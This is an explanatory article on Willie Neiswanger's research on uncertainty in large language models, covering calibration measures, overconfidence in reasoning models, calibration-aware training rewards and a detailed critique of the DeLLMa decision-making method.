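# Willie Neiswanger's research on uncertainty in large language models

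## What does Neiswanger say about uncertainty in language models?

A large language model writes text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing. Many of its answers are right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly. Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong, or how widely the true answer may vary. Willie Neiswanger, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), was working on it before ChatGPT came out and has co-written three papers that deal with it in language models.

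Neiswanger finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 and then did postdoctoral research at Stanford. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, announced his appointment in September 2023, effective January 2024. Much of his earlier research concerns expensive experiments in fields like nuclear fusion, materials and particle accelerators. Uncertainty estimates help researchers decide which of these experiments to run next, and a bad estimate wastes money. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists two works on calibrated prediction. Uncertainty Toolbox (2021) is an open-source library for measuring and improving uncertainty estimates, and *Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022) is about correcting a model's forecasts so that the stated probabilities match what happens.

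The earliest of the three language-model papers, *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022), compared ways to calibrate the small text-classifying models of the time. It appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, while Neiswanger was at Stanford, before his post at USC. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that turns a model's stated probabilities into a recommended decision, and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that five USC researchers posted that June, questioned whether research of this kind helps users. Other people, usually students, are listed first on these papers, so the claims belong to the whole group. An interview is the best source for Neiswanger's own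 views.

### The July 2025 interview

On 23 July 2025, USC's news service published *What happens when artificial intelligence faces the human problem of uncertainty?* (Kwong, 2025), a conversation with Neiswanger about DeLLMa. When Kwong asked why language models struggle with uncertainty, Neiswanger compared them with human experts, who can express degrees of confidence and admit where their knowledge runs out. Models, he said, typically answer "with apparent confidence regardless of whether they're drawing from well-established patterns" or making predictions that go beyond the available data.

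The comparison slightly overrates experts. Liu and colleagues, including Neiswanger, write that human decisions are often highly irrational when people work without a formal method. But his point about models holds even if experts are worse at this than he suggests, because readers can't use tone to tell solid answers from guesses when the tone is always the same.

The point is also about how answers sound, not about all the information a model contains. DeLLMa asks a language model to rate possible events on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which suggests that its designers thought the ratings had some value. The most natural reading of Neiswanger's view is therefore that models can supply useful information about likelihood when asked in the right way, and that ordinary answers leave it out.

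He told Kwong that the method may help businesses plan in uncertain markets, help physicians allow for uncertainty in symptoms and test results, and give individuals better advice on everyday choices. He presented these uses as possibilities and cited no trial in a hospital or company. At the time, his group was looking at further applications in logistics, health care and operations research (the mathematics of running an organisation efficiently).

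Neiswanger said his next step was what he calls human auditability. He wants interfaces that show users why a model made a particular decision and why that decision is the best one available. Unlike a confidence score, which helps users decide whether to check an answer, these explanations would give them reasoning they can examine.

### Calibration and discrimination

In this field, confidence means the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is correct. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration has to be judged over many answers, because a single answer can't show whether 80% was the correct figure, just as one rainy day can't show whether a forecast of an 80% chance of rain was correct.

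The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Xiao and colleagues compute it by sorting a model's predictions into ten bins of equal width by confidence, so that predictions between 80% and 90% go together, and so on. Within each bin they take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

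$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of predictions, $K$ the number of bins, and $|B_k|$ the number of predictions in bin $k$.

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it reports 90% confidence and gets 80% right. On the other 40 it reports 60% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

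$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.$$

The model is overconfident on the larger group and slightly underconfident on the smaller one. The formula takes absolute values, so the two errors add up instead of canceling. Comparing average confidence (78%) with average accuracy (74%) over all 100 answers would give a difference of 0.04, half the error the formula gives.

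The model got 48 answers right in the large group and 26 in the small one, or 74 out of 100. Suppose it instead reported 74% confidence on every question. All 100 predictions would fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 74%, so the ECE would be zero. The model would be perfect by this measure, but its confidence would be useless for identifying wrong answers.

The original scores are more helpful despite their worse ECE. A person with time to check 40 of the 100 answers could use them to pick the 40 low-confidence answers and would catch 14 of the 26 errors. With the flat 74%, they could only pick at random and would catch about 10 on average.

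The flat score lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A flat score gets 0.5, the same as random guessing, and a perfect separator would get 1. The original invented model does only slightly better than the flat score, at about 0.59.

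A flat score can mislead researchers who report only ECE and accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on a widely used image classifier. They estimated its average accuracy on 10,000 images, then reported that one figure as its confidence on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 out of 100. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, reduced it only to 2.59. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% throughout, so ECE and accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Measures that also penalise uninformative probabilities did reveal it; one of them, negative log-likelihood, more than doubled. Chidambaram and Ge note that ROC-AUC can also expose a flat score.

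A model can also fail in the opposite way. It might assign 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its discrimination would be perfect, since ranking the answers by confidence would separate right from wrong. But a user who saw only one answer, marked "98%", would trust it and be wrong every time.

### Kinds of uncertainty

A confidence score compresses several different reasons for doubt into one number. Devic and colleagues distinguish three.

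- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from the model's own limits, such as too little training data or the wrong kind of model for the task. A better model could reduce it.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from chance or missing information in the situation itself. Their example is two patients with identical symptoms, one of whom has the flu and the other an allergy. More training data won't separate them.
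- **Distributional uncertainty** arises when the data a model meets in use differ from the data its developers trained or tested it on. Researchers call the difference distribution shift.

The distinction affects how someone should respond to a low score. If a model gives a flu diagnosis a 50% probability because it lacks medical knowledge, a specialist may be able to do much better. If it gives 50% because half of all patients with those symptoms have the flu, a specialist looking at the same symptoms can't do much better, so it makes sense to order a test or choose a treatment that is safe whether or not the patient has the flu.

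Distribution shift is worse because it can make the score unreliable without anyone noticing. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers can prepare for snow if they expect it, but a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay well calibrated under shifts nobody expects.

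Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* and found that popular definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty directly contradict each other. They add that the definitions lose their meaning once a model can interact with its user. In the flu case, for example, the uncertainty is irreducible only as long as the symptoms are the only information available, and a model that can ask the patient another question may remove it. The terms are still useful for describing a fixed problem with fixed information.

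### The safety argument

Why should any of this matter for safety? Rudner and Toner describe the general hope as systems that "know what they don't know", which would be useful where they perform well and harmless where they don't. Applied to people who use language models, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot check every answer a model gives.
2. So they have to choose which answers to rely on and which to check.
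3. To choose well, they need confidence that tracks accuracy.
4. So safe use and oversight of these models require calibrated uncertainty.

The claim that calibration is a "prerequisite" for human oversight is an inference from Neiswanger's work. He does not lay out the argument in this form, and the wording is not his. His papers and the interview support some of the steps much better than others.

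Neiswanger mostly assumes the opening step. He comes closest to stating it when he tells Kwong that models are valuable partly because they can quickly take in and summarise large amounts of information. We can fairly safely infer from this that someone with the time to redo that reading would need the model less.

Xiao and colleagues call it "paramount" that language models communicate when to rely on their predictions and when not to, especially where the stakes are high. Devic and colleagues say that people quantify uncertainty in language models mainly to let users know when to trust an output.

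In the clearest passage on step 3, again from 2022, Xiao and colleagues imagine a model that helps doctors with diagnosis. If it gives patients a 90% chance of being healthy, nine in ten of them should turn out to be healthy; otherwise the figure may distort the doctors' judgment, with catastrophic consequences. Xiao and colleagues call low calibration error "crucial", "especially in safety-critical applications". Liu and colleagues say that models that recommend decisions can be overconfident without proper calibration, which makes them unlikely to decide reliably under uncertainty. The size of the probability can matter even when the classification doesn't change. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a classifier would label neither eye as likely diseased.

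But the doctor example requires only calibration, and step 3 also requires discrimination. If 90% of a clinic's patients are healthy, a model that reports "90% healthy" for every patient meets the standard Xiao and colleagues set in the example, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whom to examine first. Even calibration and discrimination together may not be enough, since a person still has to read the score and respond to it sensibly. Devic and colleagues, including Neiswanger, dispute that calibrated probabilities alone improve people's decisions.

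The conclusion has the least support. "Crucial" is a strong word, but something can be crucial to a good system even if the system could be used safely without it. *Enhancing trust in large language models via uncertainty-calibrated fine-tuning*, a paper on the research site of the bank Capital One, comes close to the stronger claim when it describes reliable uncertainty estimation as "a key requirement for deploying LLMs safely". Rudner and Toner more cautiously see uncertainty estimates as an additional layer of safety, and warn that designers must allow for a model being highly confident but wrong when given unfamiliar input.

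Oversight is even further from what the USC papers cover. Devic and colleagues limit their claims to methods meant to help a human user decide, and leave out methods for improving fully autonomous agents. When Neiswanger and his co-authors discuss supervising a model's decisions, they focus on auditability, which Liu and colleagues define as the ability to explain decisions and verify their quality, and call essential for practical use in many real problems. A farmer choosing a crop with DeLLMa could see that the model had rated a drought "unlikely", and could object if the local forecast was for a dry year. A farmer without a forecast would still need to know how often the things this model calls unlikely actually happen.

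## How well do language models know when they are wrong?

Researchers need a large set of questions with known answers to check how often outcomes that a model rates as unlikely actually happen. Xiao and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in 2022 on small text-classifying models. Much of their practical advice is now outdated, but studies of newer models keep finding, as they did, that confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material.

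### The 2022 comparison

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, had already tested the calibration of two such models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both were well calibrated on familiar data, and on unfamiliar data their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines'.

Xiao and colleagues added three models, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They used each of the five in a base version (109 to 140 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large version (335 to 350 million). They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on labelled examples) for three tasks. Each task had a second test set from a different source.

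| Task | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? | IMDb film reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews | 25,000 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | MNLI, text from many genres | SNLI, image captions only | 392,702 |
| Which of four endings best continues a sentence? | SWAG | HellaSWAG, an adversarial variant | 73,546 |

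They ran each setting six times with different random seeds and released benchmarks covering 120 pipelines, each a combination of model, size, correction method and training loss. Besides ECE, they measured how often a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one, which tests discrimination. They plotted the calibration errors instead of tabulating them, so the paper is more useful for ranking the errors than for finding their exact sizes.

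All five models were worse calibrated on the unfamiliar data, and XLNet's calibration deteriorated most. ELECTRA did best overall, with calibration error at or near the lowest on every task, the fewest wrong answers and the best discrimination. Xiao and colleagues suspect that its unusual training helped: ELECTRA learned by spotting words that another model had swapped into a text, while BERT learned largely by filling in blanks. They could not confirm this because the five models also differ in how much text they learned from (16 to 161 gigabytes), and the team lacked the resources to retrain them from scratch to separate the causes.

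The large versions were better calibrated than the base versions on unfamiliar data. On familiar data they were slightly worse, except in sentence completion, where they were clearly better. They also made fewer mistakes on both kinds of data, so Xiao and colleagues recommend the larger model to anyone who has the resources to run it.

### Temperature scaling and its rivals

A classifier first gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature $T$, before the conversion:

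$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of label $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose three labels have scores of 3, 1 and 0. With $T = 1$, which changes nothing, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. With $T = 2$, they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The first label is still the most likely, so accuracy stays the same, but the model is less confident. Developers choose $T$ by testing different values on labelled examples kept out of training.

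The method's weakness is that it only divides by a common number, which isn't designed to improve discrimination. With two labels, the division never changes which answers have higher confidence than others, so discrimination stays the same. With three or more labels, the order can shift a little.

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three more expensive methods:

- **Dropout sampling.** Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Here it stays on afterwards, and the method averages ten slightly different predictions for each text.
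- **Ensembles.** Developers fine-tune five copies of a model separately and average their predictions.
- **Last-layer variational inference.** The final layers, which choose the label, get a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The method draws from these ranges 50 times and averages the results.

Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by dropout sampling and then ensembles. The variational method made calibration worse. Xiao and colleagues think it can't capture uncertainty well when developers add it only during fine-tuning, after pretraining the rest of the model without it. The corrections generally helped more on unfamiliar data, probably because there was more error to remove.

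The weak result for ensembles was surprising because they had worked well on older neural networks. An ensemble is useful when its members make different mistakes. These members all started from the same pre-trained model, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that they were too alike for averaging to help much. The ensembles did reduce the number of wrong answers.

The last comparison was between training losses, the penalties that training tries to reduce, and it used only the base version of BERT. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. It keeps rewarding the model for going from 90% to 99% and beyond. Focal loss multiplies the penalty by a factor that shrinks as $p$ grows:

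$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The team set $\gamma$ to 3 for most examples and to 5 when $p$ was below 0.2. At $p = 0.5$ the factor is 0.125, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.001, so training does little to push an already confident prediction higher. Focal loss produced some of the lowest calibration errors. It was also the best of five losses at giving unfamiliar texts lower confidence than familiar ones, though false alarms were still fairly common on two of the three tasks.

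The four recommendations were therefore to use ELECTRA, the larger version of a model, temperature scaling and focal loss.

### What carries over to models that write

The advice to use ELECTRA does little to help someone choose a chatbot, and Xiao and colleagues left text generation to future work. Temperature scaling is also harder to apply to chatbots, because it needs the raw scores, which companies often don't release, and because a written answer has no fixed list of labels. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but a language model splits its probability between them.

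Even with full access, the probabilities a model assigns to its words can mislead about whether its answer is right. Many current models are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps usually settle the final answer before the model writes it, so the words of the answer look almost certain whether or not it is right. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence as a number in its response.

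The habit of testing on unfamiliar data carries over much better than the particular recommendations, as the studies of 2025 and 2026 make clear.

### Are reasoning models overconfident?

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models to answer questions from five sets and give a confidence between 0 and 100 for each answer. They worded the request in four ways. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released between December 2024 and February 2025, about two years before the best current systems.

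Confidence was typically above 85%, even on wrong answers. This mattered little on two of the older sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, because the models got over 90% right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model got less than 40% right, so confidence far exceeded accuracy. SimpleQA contains only questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once, so it exaggerates how often users would encounter this problem. It is still useful for detecting overconfidence, which high accuracy hides.

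For three of the four models, calibration error fell as accuracy rose, with correlations of nearly −1. This pattern would be expected from a model that reports roughly the same high confidence on every question. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, but each correlation is based on only five question sets.

More reasoning has mixed effects on calibration, although according to the paper's abstract, models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Mei and colleagues tested Claude and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and found that calibration improved on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose and ECE got worse. The models also became more confident on questions they got wrong at every level. Extra reasoning seems to help when it leads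 to the right answer, but otherwise it may just produce a longer argument for a wrong one.

The team gave a model's written reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked it to find flaws. In one case, this cut confidence in a wrong date from 75% to 20%. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude became more overconfident, so developers can't assume that self-review will work.

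Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that in 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on every calibration measure. This is compatible with the result from Mei and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with perfect calibration rather than with other models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports both results. Stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models, but the models tested still tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting made-up claims, and their confidence varied too little with task difficulty.

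### Rewarding calibration during training

Part of the problem may lie in the reward. In the usual training for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a lucky guess pays as much as a well-founded answer and a confident mistake costs nothing extra. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and changed the reward to

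$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% confidence scores 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, an average of $0.6 \times 0.84 - 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.36$. If it states 95%, the average falls to about 0.24. In general, if an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model gets its highest average score, $p^2$, by stating $p$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

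This second property depends on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is logarithmic, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) does use a reward based on the logarithmic score to train confidence on factual questions.

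Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA ROC-AUC | Other sets accuracy | Other sets ECE | Other sets ROC-AUC |
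|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model (second row) had an ECE of 0.37 and a ROC-AUC of 0.50, the same scores as a model that stated 100% confidence every time and got 63% right. Its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

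The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On the other question sets, though, the average gap was still 21 points. Damani and colleagues call the remaining error "often high in an absolute sense" and found that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

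*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) showed that training can improve calibration on familiar kinds of questions without improving it on others. It compared a Brier-based reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. On the kind of trivia questions used in training, the entropy reward cut ECE from 42% to 7.2% and the Brier reward cut it to 15.7%. On school maths problems, which neither version had trained on, ECE was 3.15% with the entropy reward but 33% with the Brier reward, no better than the untrained model. One maths benchmark can't show which reward is better in general.

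### Reasoning length as a warning sign

A model's reasoning may contain some information about likely errors. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long reasoning signals a wrong answer, using ten datasets and six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5. Neiswanger is not an author of this paper, but Siddartha Devic also led the 2025 position paper with him.

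Length separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with average ROC-AUC scores within two or three points of each other on a 100-point scale. For the model OpenThinker2-32B, length scored 72.8 on average, ranging from 61.6 on a set of very hard questions to 81.0 on trivia. For the larger models, adding the two signals worked better than using either one alone in 110 of 120 cases.

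Words like "maybe" and "wait" are part of the explanation. They tend to appear where the text could have gone several ways, and longer reasoning contains more of them. On the trivia questions, counting only the word "maybe" scored 81.4, slightly better than measuring the length of the reasoning. Devic, Peale and colleagues also checked whether length only reflected difficulty, and found that it still carried some information among questions of similar difficulty.

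They concluded that answer length becomes useful only after training for reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) contradicts this. On a set of maths problems, length worked about equally well in reasoning and non-reasoning models (0.872 and 0.878 on average), and the best score came from a model with no reasoning training. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They attribute the result to the task, since length can be informative only when answers vary a lot in length.

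*U-Space* (2026) found that the typical wrong answer came with 1.33 to 4.79 times as much text as the typical right one, depending on the benchmark, but the ranges overlapped too much to judge a single answer by its length. Converting length into a probability that an answer is right requires fitting it to questions with known answers, and in the maths study the signal weakened in all eight models on a benchmark not used for the fitting. A hospital that chose a length cutoff using medical exam questions would have to test it again on its own cases.

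## How can a language model's uncertainty be used to make a decision?

A good decision depends on how much each outcome is worth as well as how probable it is. In their conference slides on DeLLMa, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with fire insurance. A house worth $500,000 has a 5% chance of burning down, and a $100 policy would pay $100,000 after a fire. The owner probably won't need the policy, but its expected payout is 5% of $100,000, or $5,000, so it is well worth the price.

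Decision theory generalises this calculation. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the decision-maker values it, and compares actions by their expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability:

$$U_C(a) = \sum_{\theta} \pi(\theta \mid C)\, U(\theta, a)$$

In DeLLMa, $a$ is an action, $\theta$ is a possible state of the world and $C$ is the information available. The probability of the state given that information is $\pi(\theta \mid C)$, and the utility of taking the action in that state is $U(\theta, a)$. The best action has the highest expected utility $U_C(a)$, which is the average of $U(\theta, a)$ weighted by $\pi(\theta \mid C)$. A language model supplies the probabilities and utilities, and an ordinary program computes the average.

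### How DeLLMa works

The user supplies a goal, a list of possible actions and some background information. In one of the tests, a farmer in California wants the most profit from ten acres and has to choose one fruit to plant, using a summary of a government report on the fruit market. Liu and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. The language model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, with a few possible values for each. The fruit test has 16 factors, including the climate and each fruit's price and yield, and each factor has three values.
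2. The model rates every value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". These are verbalized probabilities. A program scores them from 6 down to 1 and divides each score by the total for that factor, so that the results add up to 100%.
3. The program draws random scenarios from these probabilities, because 16 factors with three values each allow about 43 million combinations. It pairs every scenario with every fruit, so no fruit wins just because it drew better weather.
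4. The model ranks these pairs from best to worst, 32 at a time. Some pairs appear in two batches, which links the rankings.
5. The program turns the rankings into utilities with a Bradley–Terry model.
6. It averages the utilities for each fruit and recommends the fruit with the highest average.

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn wins and losses into scores. It assumes that item $i$ has a score $u_i$ and that its chance of beating item $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

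$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The program looks for the scores that best explain the rankings. One ranking of 32 items contains 496 pairwise comparisons, so a few calls to the language model provide a lot of data.

Suppose a farmer is choosing between avocados and grapes and only the weather matters. The ratings and utilities below are invented.

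| Weather | Rating | Score | Probability | Utility of avocados | Utility of grapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | very likely | 6 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Normal | somewhat likely | 4 | 33% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wet | unlikely | 2 | 17% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The expected utility of avocados is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.9 = 0.55$. Grapes have a utility of 0.6 in any weather, so DeLLMa would recommend grapes. If all three kinds of weather were equally likely, it would recommend avocados, whose expected utility would rise to 0.67. Grapes are the better choice whenever the chance of drought is above about 43%, so the forecast only has to fall on the right side of that figure.

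The conversion from words to numbers is crude. With three possible values, no probability can be higher than 75% (a score of 6 against two scores of 1) or lower than about 8%, so a model can't express 95% confidence in a drought even when that confidence is justified. The conversion can also overstate the risk of rare disasters. In the insurance example, rating a fire "very unlikely" and no fire "very likely" would give the fire a 14% chance instead of 5%.

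### The crop and stock tests

The background information for the fruit test came from a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture report. The right answer was the fruit whose price times yield was highest the following year. In the stock test, the model received 24 months of prices and chose one of seven investments to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December. Each test had 120 problems.

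DeLLMa, using GPT-4, chose the best option in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33.3% and 35.0% when Liu and colleagues simply asked it for a decision. The costs were similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 per problem for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview.

GPT-4 also did badly without DeLLMa. In one comparison, it listed the unknown factors, judged their likelihood and then made the decision itself. This method, which is close to DeLLMa without the sampling and arithmetic, didn't help much. On longer lists of options, the simpler methods often did worse than random guessing.

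All these models date from 2023 and 2024. The comparison can't show whether a model from late 2026 would still need DeLLMa's help.

The test problems are also much less varied than one would expect from their number. Each set of 120 consists of every combination of two or more of the same seven items, and the answers all come from one year's harvests or one month's share prices. One could therefore answer all 120 fruit problems from a single ranking of the seven fruits by revenue. The top-ranked fruit is the right answer in 63 of them and the second-ranked in another 31.

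Random choice would score about 30%, so o1-preview barely beat chance. But someone who knew only which fruit was best, and guessed whenever it wasn't on the list, would score about 69% on average, not far below DeLLMa. Someone who ranked all seven correctly except for swapping the top two would score exactly 73.3%. DeLLMa works through each problem separately, so its errors may not follow this pattern, but one right or wrong belief about a fruit can decide dozens of problems. The simpler methods may also have fallen below chance by repeating the same mistake in every list that contained a particular fruit.

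Having only one outcome per test makes it hard to separate good judgment from luck. In an example that Liu and colleagues present as a success for DeLLMa, the farmer chooses between apples and grapefruit. The latest figures were about $4,600 an acre for apples and about $11,100 for grapefruit. GPT-4 on its own chose grapefruit, which seems reasonable, but DeLLMa chose apples, which earned more the next year.

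DeLLMa's reasoning here was poor. In the scenario it ranked highest, the farmer plants apples, whose price rises while their yield stays the same, but the price and yield of grapefruit also rise. Apples would have to more than double in price to match grapefruit, and DeLLMa's explanation doesn't mention this. A reader can spot the problem because DeLLMa writes out its scenarios, so the example is better evidence that people can audit DeLLMa's decisions than that those decisions are good.

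Another of GPT-4's failures had little to do with uncertainty. It chose grapes over avocados because grapes yield more per acre. Avocados were the right answer, and multiplying the prices and yields in the prompt gives about $6,970 an acre for avocados and $6,280 for grapes.

Some newer tests are much broader. For example, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 forecasting questions. A similarly wide range of decisions, with many separate outcomes, would test DeLLMa much better.

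### Do the forecasts matter, or the structure?

Liu and colleagues deliberately made the forecasts worse to test the effect on accuracy. They made all values of a factor equally likely, removed one factor at random, or added redundant and unhelpful factors. The accuracy figures below are for the fruit problems, with 16 scenarios per fruit instead of the 64 used for the 73.3% result.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
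|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast ECE | 0.062 | 0.142 | 0.064 |
| Accuracy with the original forecasts | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy with all values equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy with one factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy with extra factors | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

Without the probabilities, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each solved only two fewer problems out of 120. Claude 3 solved ten fewer, although its forecasts were the worst calibrated. If calibration explained DeLLMa's success, removing the probabilities should have hurt the models with better forecasts more.

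For GPT-4, most of the gain therefore seems to come from imagining specific scenarios, comparing the options in each and averaging the results. Going from 16 to 64 scenarios per fruit raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.3%, a difference of 16 problems, which is eight times the effect of using its forecasts.

However, the experiment may understate the value of the forecasts. DeLLMa's ranking prompt includes the likelihood ratings, and if they stayed there when the sampling probabilities were made equal, GPT-4 could still have used them. In the apple example, it favoured a scenario partly because continued drought was "very likely". Using the ratings this way is a flaw in the method, because utility should measure how good an outcome would be if it happened. The sampling already accounts for how likely the outcome is, so DeLLMa can count the same probability twice.

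The evidence that the forecasts were calibrated is also weak. The researchers looked up what had happened to factors such as prices and climate, but the full fruit forecast has only 16 factors, so a low ECE could easily be luck. The published version of the paper adds a check that replaces the true values with random ones. This gave an average ECE of 0.135 for GPT-4, 0.157 for Claude 3 and 0.113 for Gemini 1.5, with standard deviations of 0.083 to 0.092. All three models' real scores were better than these averages, but by less than one standard deviation.

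### Independent factors and missing magnitudes

DeLLMa treats the factors as independent, an assumption Liu and colleagues say they made for computational simplicity. But a poor harvest often raises the price. Suppose a fruit sells for either $2,000 or $4,000 a ton and yields either 1 or 3 tons an acre, with each value equally likely. If price and yield were independent, the average revenue would be $3,000 × 2 = $6,000 an acre. If the high price always came with the small harvest, revenue would be either $4,000 or $6,000, an average of $5,000. DeLLMa would still draw the lucrative combination of a high price and a large harvest in a quarter of its scenarios, although the two never occur together.

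An error like this changes the decision only if it affects some options more than others, which is plausible here. According to the report summary, Mexico dominates the US avocado market, so a bad season in California might hardly change the price of avocados but could greatly affect the price of a fruit grown mainly in California. One remedy would be to ask the model how likely each price is after a good or a bad harvest, though this would require more questions.

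A deeper problem with the utilities is that a ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. In the insurance example, the outcomes from best to worst are no fire without a policy, no fire with a policy, a fire with a policy, and a fire without a policy. The order would be the same if the policy paid only $1,000, but its expected payout would then be $50, half the premium. Bradley–Terry scores depend only on which outcomes are ranked above which, so with consistent rankings DeLLMa would give the same advice about both policies and be wrong about one. This may do little harm when the options have similar ranges of outcomes, as some crops do. It is more serious for the high-stakes decisions that Liu and colleagues have in mind, where a rare but enormous loss can matter most.

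People agreed with the models' rankings on about two-thirds of pairs. In the preprint, the annotators were the paper's own authors, who agreed with the three models on 65% to 70% of pairs and with each other on 77.5%. The published version uses 412 pairs and adds five outside volunteers. Annotators then agreed with the models on 65% to 68% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other (67%). But they were judging a hypothetical farmer's profits, and nobody checked the rankings against a real farmer's preferences.

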